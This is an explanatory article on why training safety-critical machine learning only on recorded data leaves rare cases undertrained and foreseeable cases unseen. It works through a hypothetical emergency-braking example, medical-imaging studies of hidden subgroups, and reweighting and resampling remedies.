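# Training safety-critical machine learning only on observed data: undertrained rare cases and foreseeable cases not yet seen

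## What it means to train only on observed data

In machine learning, engineers fit a program's behaviour to examples instead of writing it out as rules. Machine learning is used to filter spam and translate text, and now also in medical imaging, self-driving vehicles, avionics and mobile robots. Many of these systems are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can cause death, injury or serious damage.

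Training examples usually come from recordings of real events, such as drives, scans or flights. Developers commonly train a system only on these recordings. The observed-data-only view is that they should train it only on situations that somebody has encountered and recorded.

Training only on observed data has two weaknesses in safety-critical systems. Some situations appear in the data too rarely for the system to learn them well. Others do not appear at all, although any competent engineer could have foreseen them.

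### Fitting a model to examples

Most safety-critical machine learning systems use supervised learning. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, describes this as training on data points that each have a known output, called a label. For example, an image might have the label "pedestrian". Training produces a function that maps new inputs to labels.

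In a hypothetical example, the makers of an emergency braking system have 1,000,000 recorded decisions. Each record has an input $x$, the sensor readings at one moment, and a label $y$ for whether the car should have braked. Of these records, 999,900 show ordinary traffic, 100 show a person pushing a bicycle across an unlit road, and none show a flooded underpass.

The model is a function $f$ with adjustable numbers inside it, often millions of them. For any setting of those numbers, $f$ turns an input into a prediction. A loss function then assigns each prediction a penalty, in the simplest case 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The average penalty over all $n$ records is

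$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{loss}(f(x_i),\,y_i)$$

and training is a search for the setting that makes this average small. The name for the procedure is empirical risk minimisation: choosing the model with the lowest average error over the training examples. "Risk" has a technical sense in this phrase. It means the expected loss over all the inputs that the system will meet in use. Nobody can compute that quantity, because nobody knows how probable each input is, so the average over the records stands in for it.

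The substitution assumes that new inputs come from the same probability distribution as the sample. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents learning as selecting among candidate rules using a sample whose examples are drawn independently from one fixed but unknown distribution. If new inputs also come from that distribution, then for any rule chosen without looking at the sample, the average loss on the sample is an unbiased estimate of the loss in use, meaning that its errors average out to zero over repeated samples.

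Engineers choose a trained model because it did well on the training sample, so its average loss on that sample understates its true risk. One remedy is to test the model on records held back from training. Another is to use a large sample, because as the number of examples grows, the average loss converges to the true risk for all candidate models at once. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) summarises this result. It fails with few examples and a very flexible set of candidates, and engineers then restrict the model's complexity.

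The same-distribution assumption is easy to break. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an introduction to the field, stresses that the distribution must not change over time. In its drug discovery example, the assumption fails from the start. The training examples are chemical compounds labeled for usefulness, but people selected them by hand, so they do not represent compounds in general.

Under this assumption, a person with a bicycle on an unlit road will turn up in about 1 of every 10,000 of the braking system's future decisions, as in the records. If the trained model gets all such cases wrong and everything else right, its average error is 0.0001. If the manufacturer then starts selling the car in a region with many unlit roads, and the share of these cases rises to 1 in 100, the same model's average error rises to 0.01, a hundred times what the engineers measured.

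### The case for observed data

There is a good deal to say for keeping to the records.

Observed data are authentic because a recording of a real road contains real physics and real people. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) surveys how engineers gather evidence that a learned component is safe. It treats data from the operational use of the planned system as relevant by definition, but calls for evidence that synthetic data, which engineers make by simulation or by altering recordings, represent the real world. It cites learned systems that suffered from simulation bugs, and lists as unsolved the general problem of showing that synthetic data are appropriate.

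If the records are a fair sample of use, each situation also makes up the same share of the training data as it will of driving on the road. If an engineer stages 50,000 flooded underpasses and adds them to the million records, flooded underpasses become overrepresented, and the car may brake hard at puddles and risk being hit by traffic close behind it.

Statistical guarantees are another reason to train only on observed data, but a weak one. They hold for inputs from the distribution that produced the training data. Once engineers add cases by hand, the training set is no longer a sample of use, and its average error no longer estimates the error in use. But a held-back set of untouched recordings still gives an unbiased estimate, whatever the engineers trained on, so the guarantees are mainly a reason to *test* on observed data.

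The main appeal of training only on observed data is probably that nobody has to guess in advance what the world is like, such as what floods look like or how people walk with bicycles. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), a philosophical analysis, describes statistical learning theory as "fully agnostic" about the shape of the distribution. The statistician Leo Breiman held a similar view. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, told Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field, that around 1998 he asked Breiman what statisticians knew about when it is safe to extrapolate beyond the data. Breiman answered "don't".

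But *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* also shows that the analysis depends on a hypothesis class, the set of candidate models, which somebody has to choose. The choice matters less when records are plentiful, because the data determine which candidate is selected. With no records of flooded underpasses, what the braking system does in one will depend entirely on the design of the model and what it learned on dry roads. Training only on observed data therefore still builds in a guess about floods, and no one has examined it. Breiman's advice does not help either, because a car on a public road cannot decline to meet a situation. It can only have a fallback, such as stopping, which somebody must have planned.

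Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) criticise risk minimisation at length in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, but they concede that it has succeeded in many domains and that explicit optimisation automatically lowers the probability of harm, which is not always true of methods in other branches of engineering.

### Where the data come from

Training only on observed data is mostly a working habit, and few engineers would defend it as a principle. The habit starts because the data exist before anyone trains a model on them.

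Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, compares the habit of training only on observed data with the routine of safety engineering, using the example of a lorry on a freeway. Safety engineers first define the operational domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, and split it into scenarios, such as a vehicle cutting in from the left. They then carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways in which the system could cause harm. In this scenario, the hazards are collisions to the front, rear and side, and leaving the road. Before designing the system, the engineers decide what risk is acceptable (Dietterich's figure is one death in 100 million hours) and derive requirements from it, such as a minimum following distance and a level of accuracy for perception.

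Dietterich describes the traditional machine learning routine as gathering data from as many sources as possible, often data that people collected for other purposes. A shorter version of the talk, *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025), cites two well-known datasets, the image database ImageNet and The Pile, 800 gigabytes of varied text. Nobody assembled either of them for use in cars or hospitals. With this routine, Dietterich says, there is no guarantee that the data cover the operational domain well or that the trained system will meet its safety requirements. If actual use concentrates on a poorly covered region, the error can be arbitrarily large. He wants engineers to collect training data deliberately so that the data cover all cases, including corner cases.

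The National Academies report makes almost the same point. The dominant method "assumes that the data have already been collected", whereas safety engineering requires somebody to specify what data to collect and how good they must be. Dietterich was a member of the committee, so this is better read as one argument that the committee came to share than as two independent findings. Still, the argument has broader support than Dietterich's slides alone, because the report is a consensus document from a committee chaired by George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania.

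The order of work is so important because an ordinary component has a written description of what it must do, while a learned component has only its training data. The National Academies explain that these training examples are the component's specification, and that it is always incomplete because nobody can record every possible combination of sensor inputs. The braking system has no requirement about flooded underpasses because no record contains one. The committee therefore wants engineers to state how much training data each learned component needs and along which dimensions the data must vary. It also finds that current learned components do not yet meet safety-critical standards. Their statistical assumptions give rare events too little weight, and nobody can guarantee that a component will work equally well in every condition it may encounter.

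The criticism of where data come from is a stronger objection to the habit of training only on observed data than to the best version of the view behind it. Someone who holds the view can reply that ImageNet was never a fair sample of anybody's roads, and that the answer is to record more of the right ones. Dietterich would agree with part of this. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), an account of a webinar on the committee's report, describes him complaining that training data are often a side effect of ordinary business processes and asking for data that reflect the full range of real conditions, such as weather and lighting. Recordings alone can provide much of that. But somebody must think of fog before sending a car out to record in it, so a person's idea of what matters has already entered the data set. Collecting data from a list of conditions is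 therefore compatible with training only on what was observed, but not with keeping guesses out.

The habit also comes partly from how the field has defined success. In the interview with Mitchell, Dietterich recalls that early researchers believed each learning problem had one right answer. Leslie Valiant's theory of "probably approximately correct" learning dropped that requirement in the 1980s. A successful algorithm now only had to produce an approximately correct answer with high probability, and it could produce junk in the remaining cases. This standard was sensible for many uses, but safety-critical systems need more. In the webinar that Frueh reports, Pappas says machine learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, while engineers of safety-critical systems would like an error rate of $10^{-9}$. The invented braking model that misses every person with a bicycle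 is right in 99.99 percent of its decisions, yet its error rate is still 100,000 times higher than those engineers would like.

### Why a low average is not enough

Kush Varshney, then at IBM Research, argued in 2016 that even if the records were a perfect sample of use, minimising the average error would not be enough for some applications. He developed the argument further with Homa Alemzadeh.

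Varshney defines safety as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. An unwanted outcome is a harm only if the loss exceeds some threshold; a badly chosen news story does not qualify. Risk is the expected loss, which one can calculate if one knows the probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that someone could in principle repair, and it leaves the probabilities unknown or only partly known. Empirical risk minimisation addresses the risk but not the uncertainty.

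One of the gaps he finds is in the loss function, which typically measures the distance between prediction and truth, regardless of who gets hurt. For example, suppose version A of the braking model misses all 100 people with bicycles but makes no other errors, so its average error is 0.0001. Version B brakes for all 100 but also brakes needlessly in 200 ordinary situations, so its average error is 0.0002. An engineer who goes by average error would keep A. But if missing a person is as bad as a thousand needless stops, A's errors are as bad as 100,000 needless stops, compared with 200 for B.

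This gap is the easiest to close, because engineers can weight each error in the loss function by the harm it would cause. The National Academies make a similar recommendation, that error rates should be much lower in scenarios with severe harms than in others. Someone who favors training only on observed data can therefore accept this objection to plain average error and still hold that view.

The problem is more serious where there are no records at all. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that even a sample from the true distribution may be absent from large parts of the space of possible inputs, because the probability there is small. The model's behavior in those parts depends entirely on its inductive bias, the preference for some functions over others that comes with the choice of model. In the braking example, suppose two models agree on all 1,000,000 records, but one stops before a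 flooded underpass and the other drives in. Their average errors are identical however the records are weighted, since there is no record of a flooded underpass to give weight to.

The sample may also come from a distribution other than the true one, and there may be no way to find out which. Standard corrections for a mismatch then lack the information they need.

The last gap is between a model's average error in the long run and its error over a small number of uses. A hospital may apply a diagnostic model to only a handful of patients, whose results can be far worse than the average. Varshney remarks that for these patients, the largest error matters more than the average.

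He does not claim that this applies everywhere, and he divides applications into two types. Type A supports consequential decisions, such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing. Type B has low stakes and huge scale. For example, a web portal choosing its top story trains on billions of data points and can run experiments on its visitors. For Type B, he says, minimising average error is sufficient. Automated driving fits neither type well. It has the stakes of Type A, but a fleet of cars makes an enormous number of decisions, so the point about a handful of patients is much weaker. The later paper with Alemzadeh drops the two types and treats physical systems such as cars and surgical robots as a separate class. The difficulty it identifies in these systems, and the one that matters for a braking system, is that the space of outcomes is too large for training samples to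 give even mild coverage of it.

One objection to the definition comes from some decision theorists, who hold that all uncertainty can be expressed as probabilities. Varshney mentions this view but keeps the distinction. On their account, an engineer should assign a probability to flooded underpasses and include them in the expected loss. Even if they are right, the probability would have to come from weather statistics or somebody's judgement, because the driving records contain no flooded underpasses. An engineer who supplies it is no longer relying only on observed driving data, so the objection may count against Varshney's terms but doesn't support the observed-data-only view.

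### Four kinds of case

To distinguish the two weaknesses, it helps to sort situations by whether the recorded data contain them and whether engineers could have foreseen them.

| Kind of case | In the training data? | Could engineers name it in advance? | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | Yes, often and in many variants | Yes | Ordinary traffic |
| Undertrained | Yes, but too rarely or in too few variants to learn reliably | Usually | A person pushing a bicycle across an unlit road |
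| Foreseeable unseen | No | Yes | A flooded underpass |
| Unforeseen | No | No | A type of vehicle that nobody had thought of when the records were made |

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A hundred recordings of one person on one night are much less useful for training than a hundred of different people on different roads, so a count alone does not show whether a case is undertrained. Whether something was foreseeable depends on who was asked and how hard they thought about it. A model first trained on a very broad collection of images might respond sensibly in the underpass anyway, but the braking records would not show whether it does.

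The distinction between foreseeable unseen cases and unforeseen cases matters most for the argument, but empirical risk minimisation cannot draw it, because neither kind contributes to the average loss. The two differ only in what people know, and an engineer who trains only on records does not use that knowledge. The same distinction arises when the National Academies discuss detectors for novel inputs. They observe that collecting novel inputs is paradoxical, because anyone who has them will usually want to train on them, and then they are no longer novel. Engineers can collect and train on examples of a foreseeable case such as the flooded underpass, but not of an unforeseen one. The only protection beforehand against an unforeseen case is a system that notices something unfamiliar and has a fallback. Even this protection assumes that the training data vary in all the important ways in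 which new things will differ, which the committee says nobody can check before deployment.

Ashmore and colleagues ask that data for a safety-critical system be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Balance concerns the distribution of features within the data set, and for a classifier mainly the number of samples in each class. They call this an internal perspective because one can judge it from the data set alone. Completeness concerns how the samples spread over the domain of possible inputs, and whether suitable combinations of features are present. This perspective is external because it compares the data with the intended operational domain. The 100 people with bicycles illustrate a lack of balance, and the missing underpass illustrates a lack of completeness. Completeness is broader than missing cases, however, and also covers problems such as a misleading correlation between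 an animal and the background of its photograph.

The two failures differ greatly in how hard they are to find. Imbalance between classes can be found by counting the examples in each class, which Ashmore and colleagues call straightforward, but this requires that someone has labelled the relevant classes. If the braking records are labelled only "brake" and "do not brake", counting can't separate the 100 people with bicycles from all the other reasons to brake. The survey lists finding small, isolated groups like this as an open problem.

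The list also includes measuring completeness against the operational domain, where the records are less help. Engineers can search a data set for large empty regions, meaning combinations of feature values with no samples, but only among the features somebody recorded. If water depth is not one of them, the flooded underpass does not show up as a gap, and the makers of the braking system could go through all 1,000,000 records without finding a sign that anything is missing. They would have to start from the conditions on the road. The survey suggests consulting domain experts and listing the factors that can vary in the domain. It also suggests looking separately at faults in the system's own parts. A complete data set needs to cover both operational conditions, such as a fly on the camera lens, and failures, such as a cracked lens.

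## Why situations that were recorded can still be undertrained

A situation can be in the training data and still have little effect on the trained model, because training reduces the average error over all the records. In the braking example, only 100 records, or 0.01 percent of the total, show a person pushing a bicycle across an unlit road.

### How a rare case loses influence

Suppose that partway through training, the braking model gets half of the bicycle cases and 1.00 percent of the ordinary traffic cases wrong. Correcting all the bicycle errors would fix 50 decisions in 1,000,000. Cutting the ordinary error rate from 1.00 to 0.99 percent would fix about 100. This small improvement in ordinary traffic would therefore reduce the average error, the measure used in training, about twice as much as correcting every bicycle error.

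The training procedure weights the records in the same proportions. It usually starts with random values for the numbers inside the model. For each number, it calculates how the average loss would change if that number rose slightly, and the list of these slopes is the gradient. It then moves every number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times. (A loss of 0 or 1 has no usable slope, so engineers train with a smooth loss that falls as the model assigns more probability to the right answer.) Since the loss is an average over the records, the gradient is too, and each recording has a weight of one millionth in it.

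Computing the gradient over all 1,000,000 records at every step would take too long, so engineers estimate it from a small random batch. With batches of 256, the chance that a batch contains no bicycle case is $0.9999^{256}$, or about 97.5 percent. One pass through the data takes about 3,900 batches, and only about 100 of them contain a bicycle case, usually a single one among 255 ordinary examples. The other 3,800 steps use no bicycle cases, and some may undo what the model had learned about bicycles.

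Rare cases recover some influence late in training. With the usual smooth losses, an example the model already gets right with confidence has a gradient close to zero, so the examples it still gets wrong dominate the average gradient. How much this helps depends on whether the model has enough capacity to fit the rare cases without losing accuracy elsewhere, and on how long engineers train it.

### The curse of rarity

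Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, give this problem a mathematical form. Henry Liu is at the University of Michigan and Shuo Feng at Tsinghua University in Beijing. If $Y_i$ is the gradient on example $i$, the estimate from $n$ examples is

$$\tilde{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i.$$

One analysis splits all events into normal ones and rare critical ones, and studies the case where only the critical events contribute to the true gradient.

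They do not give a formula for the relative error of the estimate, but a simple version follows from their set-up. Let critical events have probability $p$, let each of them have the same gradient, and let normal events have none. The estimate is then proportional to the number of critical examples in the batch. That number is $np$ on average and typically varies by about $\sqrt{np}$, so the relative error is roughly

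$$\frac{\sqrt{np}}{np}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

In the braking example, $p$ is 0.0001. With a batch of 256 records, the relative error is about 6, so the typical error is about six times the quantity the engineers want to estimate. With all 1,000,000 records, the relative error is 10 percent. If the bicycle cases were 100 times rarer, the engineers would need 100 times as many records for the same precision.

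Liu and Feng's theorem covers a less favourable situation, in which the gradients of normal events cancel out on average but are not individually zero. If gradients are typically the same size for normal and rare events, the variance of the ordinary estimate is at least $1/p$ times that of an estimate that leaves out the gradients of normal events. In the braking example, that is 10,000 times. The relative error then grows roughly as $1/(p\sqrt{n})$, so even with all 1,000,000 records, the noise would be about ten times the signal. Liu and Feng say that the variance grows "exponentially" with rarity because they define rarity as the negative logarithm of $p$, which means that the variance grows in inverse proportion to $p$ itself.

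The argument assumes that gradient size is roughly independent of the kind of event, which Liu and Feng expect mainly at the start of training, when the model's parameters are still random. It also assumes that normal events contribute nothing on average. This suits their own example, in which a model learns to make simulated vehicles behave dangerously to test a self-driving car, because such a model has nothing to learn from quiet traffic. It suits a braking system less well, because ordinary frames contain people and bicycles and also show when not to brake. Liu and Feng say that this second assumption only simplifies the theory, and that a near-zero contribution from normal events would lead to much the same result.

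In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) argue that the set of critical events must include near misses in which the car avoided a crash, as well as crashes, because the gradient has to reflect both successes and failures.

Averaging over many batches reduces the problem shown by the figure for a batch of 256, but not the one shown by the figure for the whole data set. Training takes small steps, so the noise of many batches partly averages out, and one full pass includes all 100 bicycle cases. However, the data set still contains only those 100. The problem also gets worse as cars improve, because a safer car produces fewer critical events to learn from. The paper contains a proof and no experiment, though it cites earlier work by the same group in which concentrating on critical events greatly reduced the variance.

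### Fitting every example and still failing

A large neural network usually won't ignore the 100 bicycle cases, even though they are rare. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) reports that deep networks typically get 95 to 100 percent of their training examples right, even where they score only 50 to 80 percent on test data. The same training methods reach over 90 percent on ImageNet's training images even when the labels are random. A large enough braking network would probably get all 100 bicycle recordings right, but that would be very little evidence that it would handle the next person with a bicycle correctly.

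Feldman, then at Google Research, calls a label memorised if the model gets the example right after training on it but probably would not have without it. If a network brakes correctly for a recording with probability 1 after training on it, and 0.3 after retraining without it, the memorisation score is the difference, 0.7.

His account of why networks memorise assumes that each class is a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species of bird seen from different angles. Their frequencies have a heavy tail, meaning that many subpopulations are individually rare but together make up a substantial share of the data. In a sample of $n$ examples, many subpopulations therefore appear exactly once. Some of these have a true frequency of around $1/n$ and are likely to appear again in use, while others are much rarer and hardly ever will. A single example isn't enough to tell the two kinds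 apart, so to get the useful ones right, a learner has to fit the others too.

In Feldman's example, there are 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 samples, and the frequency of the $i$-th most common subpopulation is proportional to $1/i$. About 17 percent of the samples are then the only one from their subpopulation. He calculates that a learner that fails to fit these samples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable. For ten equally common classes, the lowest achievable error rate is about 15 percent, which comes from subpopulations with no samples.

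Memorising rare examples may be necessary for good performance, but it isn't sufficient. Feldman's argument also requires what he calls coupling, which means that the model's prediction on one member of a subpopulation tends to agree with its prediction on the others. He shows that this holds for some simple classifiers and thinks it likely for deep networks. Where coupling is weak, a network can fit a recording and still fail on the next case of the same kind. For instance, it might get one bicycle recording right because of a reflective sign behind the person. Any detail that singles out the recording is enough to bring the loss on it close to zero. The gradient from that recording is then also close to zero, so further training does little to make the network rely on something more useful than the sign.

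Some indirect evidence suggests that memorisation matters in practice. Differentially private training, which limits the effect of any single example on the model, prevents a network from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites results in which it lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8 to 82.7 percent. But private training also adds noise, which can itself do harm, and the overall scores do not show which images the model stopped classifying correctly. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, says that some memorised examples from the tail do not help with any test case, and that measuring memorisation does not distinguish mislabelled examples from useful ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization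 Through Composition* (2025) is more optimistic, and argues that a model can combine memorised rare features to handle new cases.

If Feldman is broadly right, rare cases are undertrained for different reasons in small and large models. A small or briefly trained model fits them poorly because they contribute so little to the average loss. A large network fits them anyway but lacks information, because 100 recordings may not be enough to show what people with bicycles have in common. Giving the recordings more weight directly helps only with the first problem.

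### Too few variants

A camera that takes ten pictures a second can record 100 frames of a single encounter in ten seconds, all showing the same person, bicycle, coat and road.

*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) shows how few examples of rare cases real driving data can contain. The researchers combined 11 existing driving data sets into one of 423,798 images, and people checked every image for 90 classes of rare objects and scenes, such as wheelchairs, deer, firefighters and fog. Of the 344,966 images in the training and validation parts, each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250, and some appear in fewer than 50. Those last classes appear in less than one image in about 6,900, which is not far from the one in 10,000 of the invented bicycle cases.

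These few images also have to cover a lot of variety. Embacher and colleagues cite tractors, which belong to one class but differ greatly in shape, size and colour. The images can also come mostly from one source. For example, 76 percent of the training images of caravan trailers are from a single data set. A model that the team trained further on SearchAD still found caravan trailers in images from at least 6 of the 11 data sets, but it had already learned from a large collection of captioned images, which may have supplied the missing variety.

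Combining data sets helps, but only one of the 11 in SearchAD contains all 90 classes in its training and validation images. KITTI, a well-known set with 14,999 images in SearchAD, contains 47. Some data sets that specialise in rare objects seem to have more examples because their makers selected scenes containing them. Embacher and colleagues estimate that rare classes are often about ten times more frequent in one such set, CODA, than in their own unselected images.

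Engineers also have to find the rare images before they can label them. Embacher and colleagues tested how well current models retrieve a class from a description or from sample pictures. The best model not trained on SearchAD reached a mean average precision of 14.27 percent, where 100 percent would mean ranking all the right images first for every class. Common classes were generally easier to find than rare ones, but object size also mattered. One model scored 13.51 percent on the largest third of objects and 1.45 percent on the smallest third. The test measures image search rather than how a car would behave, but it suggests that engineers could have few labelled examples of a rare situation to train on even if a fleet had recorded it many times.

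### Small isolated regions

A model can learn to handle some rare cases from similar common ones. A person pushing a bicycle under a street lamp looks much like a person walking there, so a model that brakes for the person walking will probably brake for the person with the bicycle too. Other rare cases form a small region of the input space, called a small disjunct, with no similar cases of the same label nearby.

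Suppose the braking records include 3 images of a person lying in the road at night. These look more like the 300 images of tarpaulins, shadows and flattened boxes, for which the right decision was not to brake, than like other images of pedestrians. If a model gives the same answer for all 303 images, it makes 300 errors by braking and 3 by not braking, so empirical risk minimisation favours not braking. The 300 similar images therefore push the model towards the wrong answer for the person in the road.

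A flexible enough network can separate the 3 images from the 300 by drawing a tight boundary around each of the 3. The next person lying in the road, in a different position, may fall outside all three boundaries, which in Feldman's terms means the coupling is weak. This problem cannot be detected by counting examples, since 3 images of a person standing beside a lamp post might be enough. The regions also do not have to match categories that people have names for. Feldman notes that subpopulations depend on how the learning algorithm represents its inputs, often at a fairly low level.

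### Accuracy and frequency in image models

The clearest measurements of how accuracy depends on the number of examples come from models that learn from images and captions on the web. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) covers ten versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and 24 models that generate images from text. People often describe such models as "zero-shot", meaning that they can recognise or draw things without specific training for the task. The researchers examined whether the training data had already contained those things.

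Researchers counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets occurred in five training sets, the largest with about 400 million image-text pairs. They searched the captions for each concept's name, ran an image-tagging model on the pictures, and counted only the pairs where both methods found the concept. Performance on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of its frequency, so each tenfold increase in examples brought roughly the same gain. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 added 10 points of accuracy, gaining another 10 would take 10,000 examples in total.

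This correlation could arise because common concepts are more likely to have near-copies of the test images in the training data. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the tests from a set of 200 million and trained again. Accuracy fell substantially, but the trend remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial image-text pairs with a different mix of concepts.

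Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on a test of 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, than on ImageNet. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because a tropical kingbird is hard to tell from similar birds however many pictures there are. The gap was also smaller for larger models, so rarity does not lower scores by a fixed amount.

Gathering more data of the same kind doesn't change the proportion of rare cases much. Over two-thirds of the concepts studied were extremely rare relative to the size of the training sets, and concept frequencies were strongly correlated across sets, even though their makers had collected and filtered the data differently.

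Later tests looked at combinations, which matter for cases like the bicycle on the unlit road, a rare combination of common parts. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that CLIP's performance on images whose objects had never appeared together in training could be predicted from how often it had seen each object separately. That is encouraging for the braking system, which has plenty of records of people and of dark roads. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) is less encouraging. It used artificial images of concept pairs and found that CLIP's accuracy correlated strongly with how much more often the two concepts occurred together in training than their separate frequencies would predict. Larger models brought only limited gains.

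None of these studies tested a safety-critical system, and a braking system has far fewer categories to tell apart than CLIP, so the straight line on a logarithmic scale may not hold for it. The general pattern is that accuracy is worse where examples are few, and each further gain needs many more of them. This pattern is consistent enough across models and data sets that it is reasonable to expect it by default.

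### Subgroups hidden inside a class

Engineers can only count a rare case if it has a label. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different and have different consequences for the patient. If the data do not distinguish these tumours, a model can do badly on one group without anyone noticing. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification and look for it in three sets of X-rays.

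The first was a hip fracture detector that performed very well overall. A radiologist reviewed the 643 test images with fractures and labelled each by location and appearance. The model found 98.1 percent of all fractures, but only 91.1 percent of the 81 cervical fractures and 90.0 percent of the 38 that the radiologist described as subtle. Cervical fractures therefore made up about one in eight of the cases but more than half of the misses.

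For pneumothorax, in which air around the lung can make it collapse, the researchers used a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then measured performance separately for patients with and without a drain, using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Drains were present in 80 percent of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, so the model could do well by recognising the tube. Patients without a drain most need a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

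The last example shows that rarity is only one of several causes. A model that classified X-rays of bones and joints as normal or abnormal had an overall AUC of 0.91. Images with metal hardware made up only 11 percent of the abnormal ones, but the model did best on them, with an AUC of 0.98, presumably because metal is easy to see. Degenerative joint disease was the most common of the three subgroups measured, at 43 percent, but the model's AUC on it was only 0.76. The signs of this disease are subtle, and the original labels marked only 60 percent of such cases as abnormal. More examples with the same faulty labels would probably not have helped much.

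*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found a similar result in breast screening, using models that classify small areas of mammograms. The models were more likely to miss an abnormality when it involved architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of the tissue, even after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with misses, so someone who checked only those two categories could have concluded that the models missed abnormalities at about the same rate in every group.

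### Why the overall test score looks good

A test score is an average, so rare cases have as little weight in it as they had in training. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* warns that, for medical images, the larger subsets can dominate measures computed on a whole test set.

Small test sets may not contain the rare case. If one record in 10,000 shows a bicycle on an unlit road and engineers hold back 10,000 random records for testing, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them shows one. With 100,000 records, they can expect about ten such cases. If the model gets five of ten wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 19 to 81 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that it is below 1 percent, the engineers would need about 300 independent bicycle cases without an error, which would require about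 3,000,000 random records.

Even a good score on the rare cases can mislead if the engineers split the data badly. Suppose the 100 frames showing a bicycle come from one ten-second recording, and the engineers assign frames at random to training and testing. Nearly every test frame then has an almost identical frame in the training set. A network that has memorised the scene will pass, though it might fail with a different person on another road. Engineers can avoid this by putting each drive entirely in one set, but then they can't use a single encounter for both training and testing.

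The obvious remedy is to report results separately for each important group, which the pathology recommendations describe as a requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, but this requires labels for the groups. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the failures that matter to patients do not always match the information developers have, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes the same criticism of checks based on recorded categories. For example, if nobody recorded how a machine took the image, such checks cannot detect a weakness that depends on it.

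Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding unlabelled groups. Experts can list and label subgroups in advance, but they will miss any they don't think of. They can also study the model's errors, as the radiologist did with the chest drains, although a very rare group may produce too few errors to form a visible pattern. The third way is to have an algorithm cluster the test cases by the model's internal representation of them. On the pneumothorax images, this produced one cluster with many errors, in which 17 percent of patients had drains, and another with few errors, in which 84 percent did. On the images of bones and joints, it barely separated the known subgroups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* suggests that clustering can fail because training encourages a network to discard variation that is irrelevant to its labels, so a difference that causes errors may be missing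 from the representation.

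## Giving rare recorded situations more weight in training

Engineers can give a rare case more influence in training without inventing data. They can give each recording of it more weight, or search the data they already have for more recordings of it. Reweighting takes less work, but only finding more recordings adds information.

### Weighting and repeating records

A weighted loss gives every record its own multiplier $w_i$:

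$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\text{loss}(f(x_i),\,y_i)$$

When every weight is 1, this is ordinary empirical risk minimisation. The half-trained braking model from earlier gets 50 of the 100 bicycle cases and 1 percent of ordinary traffic wrong. The bicycle errors contribute 0.00005 to the average loss and the ordinary errors about 0.01. If the engineers count a missed person as 1,000 times worse than any other error, the bicycle contribution rises to 0.05, about five times that of the ordinary errors. Correcting every bicycle error then lowers the average loss about 500 times as much as cutting the ordinary error rate from 1.00 to 0.99 percent, compared with about half as much without the weights.

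Weights can reflect harm, as they do here, or make the records match a different mix of situations. The second use is called importance weighting. Each record gets the weight $q(x)/p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the situation's probability in the records and $q(x)$ is its probability where the system will be used. In the region with many unlit roads, bicycle cases are 100 times as common as in the records, so each bicycle record gets a weight of 100 and each ordinary record a weight of about 0.99. The weighted average loss over the old records then estimates the average loss in the new region.

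Resampling has nearly the same effect on the average, but it changes how often a record appears in training. If the engineers repeat each bicycle case 100 times, the data contain 10,000 copies among 1,009,900 records, and the share of bicycle cases rises from 0.01 percent to about 1 percent. About 92 percent of batches of 256 records then include at least one, compared with 2.5 percent before. This makes training steadier than a weight of 100 does, because weighting leaves most batches without a bicycle case and causes outsized updates to the model in the few that have one. However, the data still contain only 100 distinct events, with the same people, coats and roads.

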